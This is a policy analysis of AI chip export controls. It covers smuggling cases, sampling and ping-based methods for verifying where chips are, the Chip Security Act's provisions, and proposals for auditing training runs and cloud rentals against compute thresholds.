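Investigators with legal powers can obtain bank records and internal messages that researchers never see. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought the largest chip-smuggling case so far, involving $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. They allege that Supermicro's co-founder worked with a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) and a "rotating cast" of brokers to send restricted chips to China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that Company-1 is based in Bangkok and that, according to people familiar with the matter, Alibaba was one of several final customers.

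The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that allegedly went to Company-1. Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, from April and May 2025. But prosecutors also wrote that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most of those ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. It has firmer evidence for the much smaller Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports its figure of 1,776 H100s.

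Smugglers can defeat an audit of trade records by supplying false documents. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by a British security institute, describes how they falsify the certificates that name a chip's final user. They can also show inspectors replica servers that don't work while sending the real ones elsewhere. CNAS cites reports of dealers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

Some schemes start inside the United States. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a Florida front company that allegedly received $4 million from Chinese firms to buy and export Nvidia chips, and another US-based operation accused of sending $160 million worth to China between October 2024 and May 2025. Chinese firms operating in the United States can legally buy chips that they would need a licence to export. An auditor checking such a purchase would see an ordinary domestic sale, because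 the offence would occur only when someone shipped the chips abroad without a licence.

Even the manufacturer may not know where its chips have gone. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the remark as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The admission is strong evidence of smuggling because it was embarrassing for Nvidia. But Huang also testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)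 reports that Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments and that the Justice Department is also investigating.

Trade and procurement records are most useful for deciding where to look. The Malaysian gap gives customs officers a reason to open more boxes labelled as computer parts, and BIS can get the names of resellers to investigate from the C4ADS contracts. To find out which building holds a particular chip, officials would also need its serial number and some way to check the hardware itself.

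## Checking that chips are where the records say

The most direct check is to send an inspector to the building with a list of the chips that should be there. The inspector reads the chips' serial numbers from the hardware and makes sure that the servers aren't replicas. A full count of a large data centre could take weeks and interrupt customers' work, so inspectors would usually pick a sample to check.

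### How many chips an inspector has to see

Suppose a share f of the listed chips is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, so n chips picked at random are all present with a probability of about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector needs about 60 checks to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that chips are missing. If 0.5 percent are missing, the same chance requires about 600 checks. The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by the missing share.

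| Share missing | Chips missing from a stock of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 60 checks find a missing chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 598 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 6% |

The size of a large stock hardly affects how many checks are needed. Sixty checks work about as well on 100,000 chips as on 10,000 if the same share is missing. An inspector therefore needs few checks to catch a company that has sold a twentieth of its chips, but a company with 100,000 could sell 100 of them with little risk of being caught. For small stocks, the formula overestimates the number of checks needed, because an inspector who never checks the same chip twice soon covers much of the list. If five chips are missing out of 1,000, for example, 450 checks are enough.

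The formula also assumes that chips go missing one at a time, whereas smugglers tend to take whole servers. An inspector who opens 60 servers and finds eight GPUs in each has seen 480 chips, but if the missing chips were taken in whole servers, those 480 count as only 60 checks.

Travel is a bigger problem. Suppose a company has 20 sites with 1,000 chips each and has secretly emptied one of them. Checking 60 chips drawn at random from the whole list would almost certainly expose this, but inspectors would have to visit about 19 of the 20 sites. If they save money by visiting only two sites, chosen at random, their chance of picking the empty one is 10 percent, however many chips they count there.

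These figures assume that the inspector chooses the chips and gives the company little notice. A company that learns a week ahead which 60 chips the inspector wants can bring them back or relabel other chips to match. Rehman points out that the "periodic" site audits in the Chip Security Act need not be random or at short notice. Even a perfectly random sample of the declared list can't reveal undeclared chips.

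### Inspecting by video

Auditors can avoid the cost of travel by inspecting a site over a video call. In the version Avellar describes, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. To rule out a recording prepared in advance, the auditor might ask the employee to open the fourth rack on the left, pull out a server and hold its serial number next to a code the auditor has just read out.

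A company could still stage a video inspection by having an employee film the same servers twice under different labels or walk around a building in another country. Avellar also warns that a company could use AI to create a synthetic video feed. Unpredictable instructions from the auditor make faking harder, but they are weak protection if AI can generate the video in real time. Auditors could call two of a company's sites at the same time to stop it from showing the same hardware twice, though this wouldn't help against synthetic footage. Video is therefore better for settling minor queries with companies the auditor already trusts than for investigating a suspected smuggler.

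### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification lets the auditor test the chip directly. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the signature in advance because the number is new each time, and a computer without the key can't produce it.

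The timing limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most about 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a signal through fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds, it must be within 800 km, so it can't be in Shenzhen. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be in Shenzhen.

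The slower reply doesn't show that the chip is in Shenzhen. It could be in the building next door on a congested network. Cables also rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server would repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest reply. A chip can delay its reply, but it can't reply sooner than its distance allows. Setting up a computer in Singapore to forward messages to Shenzhen wouldn't help a smuggler, because the messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

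Radio and laser links carry signals about 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious auditor would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The 8-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,200 km of Singapore, which still excludes Shenzhen.

This is good evidence that a chip is outside China but poor evidence that it is in the right building. A chip that replies in 8 milliseconds could as easily be in Kuala Lumpur as in Singapore. It is also hard to rule out China when a chip is close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is within 150 km of the border, so a landmark server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to exclude China. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of chip tracking by a free-market think tank, points out that smugglers could deliberately put chips in such ambiguous areas. More landmark servers would shrink those areas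 but couldn't eliminate them.

GPS would locate a chip much more precisely than timing, but it is easier to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the AI policy think tank IAPS therefore prefers timing, which it judges precise enough for export controls.

The method fails if someone copies the key. A smuggler could then load it onto a small computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Most recent proposals keep the key in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip designed to stay secure even if other software on the machine is compromised. R Street notes that some export-controlled chips don't have one. Even when a chip does, Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adversaries with physical access could potentially extract the key, and a smuggler would have unlimited time to try. They propose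 recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but a working system would have to tell apart millions of chips of the same model.

### Chips that don't reply

A chip can respond to a ping only when it has power and a network connection, so pings miss chips in transit, in a warehouse or on a shelf of spares. Avellar lists poor visibility during shipping and warehousing as the method's main limitation. A smuggler can divert a server during this stage, before anyone has installed it. US authorities have hidden location trackers in certain shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers can help catch a particular smuggling ring, but smugglers who know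 about them can open the boxes and search for them.

Smugglers can also keep an installed chip off the internet. A cluster in Shenzhen can train a model without an internet connection, so few smuggled chips would reply from China. The auditor would mostly see chips that stop replying or never reply at all.

Chips can be silent for many innocent reasons. They break, owners switch them off, firewalls block the messages, and some legitimate data centres keep their machines offline for security. But inspectors could still use a list of silent chips to decide where to look. The cloud company from the earlier example should have 46,000 chips but is missing 800. An inspector sampling from the full list would need about 170 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip. If all the chips were on a ping system, and 2 percent of those still on site were silent for innocent reasons, about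 1,700 chips would be silent in total, nearly half of them diverted. An inspector sampling from the silent chips would need only five checks for the same chance.

Avellar recommends this kind of layering, with pings first and video or site visits when something looks wrong. It works only if someone investigates the chips that stop responding, because a regulator would miss most of the smuggling if it assumed they were faulty and would anger many customers if it assumed they were all smuggled.

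### The CSET comparison

In October 2026, Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise described in an interview with Tavenner. The paper compares five groups of methods for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

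CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with pings. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

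Part of the reason is probably that every inspection costs money, while a ping costs almost nothing once the system exists. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If an overseas inspection cost $10,000, $1 million would pay for 100 visits. A more secure system would probably cost more. According to R Street's account of the CSET study, signing replies in software is cheapest but least secure, while signing in dedicated hardware is most secure but can't cover chips that customers already have. As a compromise, CSET recommends signing in firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. It estimates that a global system would need 39 to 500 landmark servers.

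Simulating ten million scenarios makes it unlikely that the result depends on one particular guess about prices or smuggling rates. But the whole range of guesses could still be unrealistic, and there is little experience with exported chips to check it against. The comparison also measures detections per dollar rather than total detections, so a very cheap system could rank first and still miss most of the smuggled chips.

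Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations" and that physical inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He also thinks enforcement cannot stop smuggling completely and should aim to detect and disrupt the large rings.

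### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for AI chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. Eight House members introduced their own version a week later, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding another version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

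Cotton's bill required "location verification" without specifying a method, while Huizenga's amendment lists several options. Companies could rely on periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, or on pings to a trusted landmark server. A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable could instead periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for. This option would be available only if a US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries kept secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could also accept other mechanisms that show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

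An attestation is the weakest of these as audit evidence, because it comes from the company itself. It makes sense for a large American cloud provider running its own data centre in Malaysia, which would risk a great deal by lying, but it would be a poor safeguard with a little-known distributor. Much of its value therefore depends on which companies Commerce decides to trust.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
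|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring safeguards | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and proposed rules after 270 |
| What the safeguard has to show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Reporting | Licence holders must promptly report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a safeguard fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
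| Record of chip locations and end users | Optional, with information from licence holders | Optional, with information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips |
| Stronger safeguards later | Commerce must require any that it judges appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The June version is weaker in most respects. Companies would get twice as long before the safeguards became compulsory, and Commerce could decide not to make them report anything. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, and notes that Commerce could act sooner.

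The safeguard now has to show only that a chip is not in a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. This change weakens the test less than it appears to, because pings can often exclude China but can't confirm a street address. However, a chip licensed for Malaysia could turn up in Thailand without failing the test, unless Commerce had added Thailand to the list.

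The amendment would also let Commerce impose a broader reporting duty than the Senate bill's. Under the Senate bill, a company would have to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong. Commerce could instead require a report whenever a safeguard failed to give a clear result, once the company had had reasonable time to check or repair it. Those reports would include silent chips. If Commerce didn't impose this duty, a company could collect a long list of silent chips without telling BIS.

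The optional chip register would list the location and current user of each exported chip. The amendment lets Commerce collect information for the register from far more companies, including distributors, than the Senate bill does.

Both versions leave gaps. The requirements apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so a chip already in a foreign data centre would need no safeguard until it moved or changed hands. The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, where some smuggling schemes start. It also exempts hardware not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the RTX 4090s in the Shanghai tender.

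The bill's prospects improved quickly at the end of 2026. In July, lawmakers had moved to put three China-focused export-control measures into the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The text of the defence bill followed on 8 December (U.S. Congress, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld write that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Business Times confirms that the Chip Security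 Act is in the House's final version and expects Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The bill was not yet law on 9 December, and negotiators may have changed the terms of the June amendment. If the amendment's deadlines survived and the president signed the bill in late December, Commerce would have to submit its report to Congress in July 2027, publish proposed rules by September and require safeguards by the end of that year.

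### The dispute over tracking

Nvidia used to dispute that much chip smuggling was happening. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). His Senate testimony in December 2026 ended that dispute.

Opponents have a stronger argument about foreign buyers' trust. A cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that bought American chips might have to let them respond to a tracking server, knowing that the US government could keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Governments that want control over their own computing might choose Chinese chips instead. The United States would then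 lose sales and know less about the computing power in those countries, because its export controls give it little leverage over Chinese chips there.

The June amendment tries to deal with this by allowing a waiver, but Commerce could use it only if it found that the safeguards placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its other export-control powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips. Many customers might leave before it could prove all that. But the bill could also make some exports easier. It asks Commerce to recommend where chips with safeguards could face looser controls, and buyers in countries where licences are now hard to get might accept a location ping in return.

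R Street objects mainly on security grounds. It argues that adding a network path to the trusted execution environment, which protects a customer's data from compromised software and untrusted cloud operators, would give attackers a way in. It also expects attacks on the landmark servers, such as flooding them with traffic or manipulating network delays. The danger to customers' data is a serious concern, because one flaw in widely used firmware could affect a huge number of chips. But a ping only requires the chip to sign a random number, and ordinary software on the server could carry the messages, so the environment would not need its own internet connection. Attacks on the landmark servers would mainly cause false alarms, in which a correctly recorded chip looks as if it might be in China. The extra delay can't make a chip in China look as if it is in Singapore.

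Nvidia has also said that it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids them, but this is an overstatement. The June amendment says that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Commerce would therefore have no duty to require one, which is weaker than a ban. The concern has some history, because the original Senate bill told Commerce to study ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. The June amendment dropped that instruction.

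The claim that tracking is technically infeasible has held up less well. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this."

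Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Other evidence supports it, though. In 2025 Foster, who has designed computer chips himself, said that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could indicate which country the chips were in. A smuggler would not use such a tool, so it doesn't show that tracking works against someone trying to defeat the tracking. The association's word "untested" is therefore fairer than "infeasible".

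The bill's supporters also disagree about how much freedom to give companies. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praises the bill for letting companies choose between physical checks and software. The June text leaves that decision to Commerce, which may set different requirements for different regions and companies. If companies could choose, an honest one would probably pick the cheapest option, and so would a smuggler if that option were also the easiest to fool.

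Foster plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect. That would deal with the silent chips, because a smuggled GPU would lose its connection instead of just raising an alarm. It would also give foreign customers much more reason to worry that Washington could switch off their data centres.

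## Checking what the chips are used for

To find out what a chip has been doing, an auditor needs a record of its work and a way to verify that record. A ping can show that the chip is outside China, and an inspector can confirm which rack it is in, but neither shows whether it is training a language model, running a finished one for customers or forecasting the weather. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a harmful one, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

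The simplest record is a list, kept by the data centre's operator, of each job's size, its project and model, and whether it was training or inference (running a finished model). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this "low-detail" registry weak evidence, because an operator could probably falsify it if nobody re-runs any of the work. The operator could also record one large job as several small ones. A more demanding registry would hold everything needed to repeat a training run. Shavit's 2023 scheme is the most detailed proposal for tying that kind of record to particular chips.

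### From a chip to a training run

Developers split a large model's weights across many chips, so each chip holds one piece of the model at any moment. Under the scheme, the firmware briefly pauses each chip at random times, about once every ten days in Shavit's worked example. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and computes a hash of them, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the same weights can recompute the hash, but finding different weights with the same hash is practically impossible. The chip stores the hash or sends a signed copy to a server that the auditor trusts, while the weights stay with the owner.

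Inspectors then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the servers to a neutral site instead.

Smaller training runs take many more inspections to catch, because they use fewer chips and so leave evidence on fewer of them. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 770 inspections a year, and one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 24,300.

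Inspectors can't learn anything about a training run from a hash alone, so the developer has to supply a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order the model received it, the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes the run's random choices) and a series of checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved during training). The transcript must show how the run produced the hashed weights. Developers would need a transcript for every run, however small, that inspectors find on a sampled chip, because inspectors can't tell from a single piece of a model how big the whole run was.

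The auditor still has to check that the transcript is genuine. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor repeats only parts of it. Suppose the transcript has 100 segments, each ending in a checkpoint. The auditor loads checkpoint 41, trains it on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint 42. The two will never match exactly because of tiny variations in the hardware, so the auditor has to allow small differences, but a large one means the record is wrong. Re-running five segments would take about 5 percent of the original compute, but if the developer had falsified ten of the 100, five random picks would miss all of them more than half the time.

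Few developers would give a government their weights and training data. Under Shavit's scheme, they would first submit only hashes of the transcript. They would later load the real files onto a cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. The tests would run there, and the auditor would learn only the results.

Shavit designed this system but did not build or test it, and left open the problem of how to make its central component, a transcript check, both efficient and hard to fool. Data-centre chips also do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. If the owner of 100,000 H100s could exempt a fifth of them, those 20,000 chips, working at 40 percent of their peak speed, could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about two weeks.

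### Tying a model to its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of the open problem. It defines proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor of which data produced a given set of weights. The paper's own procedure uses the same kind of transcript and adds a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

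The test relies on a model's tendency to do slightly better on text it has just trained on. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and the memorisation score of a training example is

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

If the average loss is 3.20 on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training, and 3.15 on examples from the latest segment, the memorisation score is 0.05. For genuine training data, the score normally peaks at the checkpoint straight after the segment containing that data and then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such peak, the developer probably didn't produce it by training on the declared data. The auditor only has to run the model on a sample of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that with a 1 percent sample, their new tests use 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any re-running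 of segments.

They also wanted to stop a developer from inventing a different dataset that would seem to lead to the same weights, so their method calculates the random seed from the dataset itself. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes into a seed, and uses it to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would reshuffle all the data, and the memorisation peaks would appear in the wrong places.

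Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) using four GPUs. They then simulated several ways of cheating. When they joined two separate runs, the weights jumped suddenly at the join and the later model showed no trace of the earlier data. Checkpoints they faked by blending two real ones lacked the usual peak. The memorisation test could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the declared data, even if it was only 5 percent.

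Undeclared data was harder to find. The memorisation test missed it entirely, because an auditor can't test a model on text that nobody has disclosed. This is the same completeness problem that arises with chips. Re-running the affected segment did expose the extra data, even when it was only 5 percent of the segment and came from a different source. But the auditor has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected. Their method therefore can't detect copyright violations or small amounts of poisoned data. It is better suited to checking, for example, whether a tenth of the training data was secretly computer code.

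The experiments were also tiny by current standards. The GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A 10^25 FLOP run is about 1.5 million times larger. Choi and colleagues also checked the memorisation pattern in the open Pythia models, up to one with a billion weights, and found that it became clearer with size, which gives some reason for optimism.

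A more serious limitation is that the seed method needs the whole dataset, or at least large batches of it, to exist before training on it starts. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task and learns from the scores, because the attempts don't exist in advance. Reinforcement learning is now a major part of training the strongest models, so the method covers a smaller share of a typical frontier training run than it did in 2023.

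Research since 2025 has focused on how auditors could collect evidence that a developer can't easily alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps, separate devices that record the traffic between servers. Trusted chips could then re-run a portion of the declared work and check whether it fits the declaration. A big advantage of taps over Shavit's firmware is that they could work with chips already in use. The study also considers tamper-proof servers that would run only permitted work.

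*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and suggests that inspectors review the code and data of training runs on monitored clusters. For inference, software would classify what users are doing with a model, though users might be able to disguise their work. On training data, it concludes that the methods from 2023 still need more research before anyone could use them. A regulator checking a frontier developer's transcript in 2027 would have promising techniques but no established procedure.

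### Rented chips

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already have records of who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These companies can also measure power use and network traffic. They often can't see a customer's code or data, particularly if the customer rents whole servers and encrypts everything on them.

A provider can use these records to estimate the largest training run a customer could have done. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 60 days, the chips would do 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, or about 2 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40 percent of peak. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips, but can't tell whether the customer trained one large model, trained 50 small ones or answered users' questions.

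Customer checks, often called "know your customer" rules after similar rules in banking, would add to these records the same details of ownership and declared use that chip sellers can gather. The provider would have to update these details when the customer changed owners or rented many more chips. It would also need to ask whether the customer planned to rent the chips out again, because the actual user might be the customer's own client. US rules already require some of this. The conditions for certain chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the company receiving the chips to screen customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

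Until November 2026, US export law barely covered renting chips located in other countries. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

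The November rule narrows that loophole. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba now have to identify their end users. Morrison Foerster notes that the licensing threshold of about 760 H100s also applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer over several connected buildings. But a cloud company can't see what its customer rents from a competitor, so someone would have to combine both companies' records to find the customer's total.

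The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not how long they use it. A customer running 760 H100s at 40 percent of peak for a year would perform just under 10^25 FLOP. A customer with access just below the US limit could therefore complete, in about a year, a training run close to the size at which the EU's rules for the largest models begin.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, are exempt. The exemption makes economic sense, but it depends on what the chips are computing, which is what a cloud company is least able to check. A customer who declared a recommender system but trained a language model would have much the same billing records as an honest customer. An auditor would need the customer's code, or a transcript of the kind Shavit proposes, to tell the difference.

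Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS warns that those that carry on without one could face export restrictions. The agency might also punish countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions among the possible penalties. These threats are much stronger against an operator that wants to buy more American chips than against one that already has all the chips it needs.

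The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. Separately, the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access itself.

### Deciding which runs to audit

Nobody could check every training run, so regulators need a rule for choosing which to check, usually a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires anyone to re-run parts of the training, but auditors could use either threshold to choose whose transcripts to request.

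Compute is a practical trigger because developers can estimate it before a run begins, and auditors can compare the figure with the number of chips and how long they ran. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the relationship changes as developers find better methods.

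Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. This is the price of running a finished model, whereas the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train one, so the estimate doesn't imply that a 10^25 FLOP threshold becomes 13 times less useful every year.

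A training run can get cheaper even if it uses the same number of operations. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $14 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $140 million. If rents halved, the smaller run would cost $7 million. More companies could afford to cross the EU's threshold, so regulators would have more runs to audit, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be no more capable than before.

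Better training methods, by contrast, reduce the auditor's workload. They lower the number of operations needed for a given ability, so models that would once have crossed the threshold now stay below it. If this number falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. Someone who mistakenly used the 13-fold figure would expect that drop in 11 months.

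| Change | Operations to reach a given ability | Cost of a 10^25 FLOP run | Effect on audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or rents get cheaper | Same | Lower | More runs cross the threshold |
| Training methods improve | Fewer | Same | More capable models stay below it |
| Finished models get cheaper to run | Depends on the cause | Same | None directly, but more people can use capable models |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. A model may need little compute to run because it is small, and small models often take less compute to train. But developers also make small models by training them on the answers of much larger ones. The small model's own training run may then be far below the threshold, even though it depended on a larger model whose training run was far above the threshold.

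Regulators can respond to better methods by lowering the threshold, but audits then become more expensive. In Shavit's example of an owner with 100,000 H100s, lowering it from 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25 multiplies the number of inspections by 13, and lowering it to 5.8 × 10^23 requires more than 13,000 a year. Keeping the threshold fixed would be cheaper, but auditors would gradually miss models with abilities that had once justified an audit. Shavit answers that the greatest concern may be runs near the frontier, which will probably remain large and easy to find. That is a good argument if the aim is to examine new abilities when they first appear, but it is much less reassuring if the aim is to stop a known dangerous ability from spreading.

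Another option is to add a criterion that doesn't depend on compute. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The Commission's approach is better suited to efficient models, but someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies.

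### Split runs and later improvements

A developer can spread one training run over several data centres. Each operator then sees only part of the run, and every part may be below the threshold. Customer records would reveal the total only if somebody combined them, which is difficult when the operators are in different countries. Shavit also considers several owners who each lend a small share of their chips to a joint run, and suggests sampling from all the owners' chips as if they had a single owner. This takes many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

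Weight fingerprints would help here. A chip in any of the data centres would hold a piece of the same model, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained that piece. A genuine transcript would describe the whole run, including the parts that took place at other data centres. This is an advantage over billing records, but it depends on every site having chips with the right firmware.

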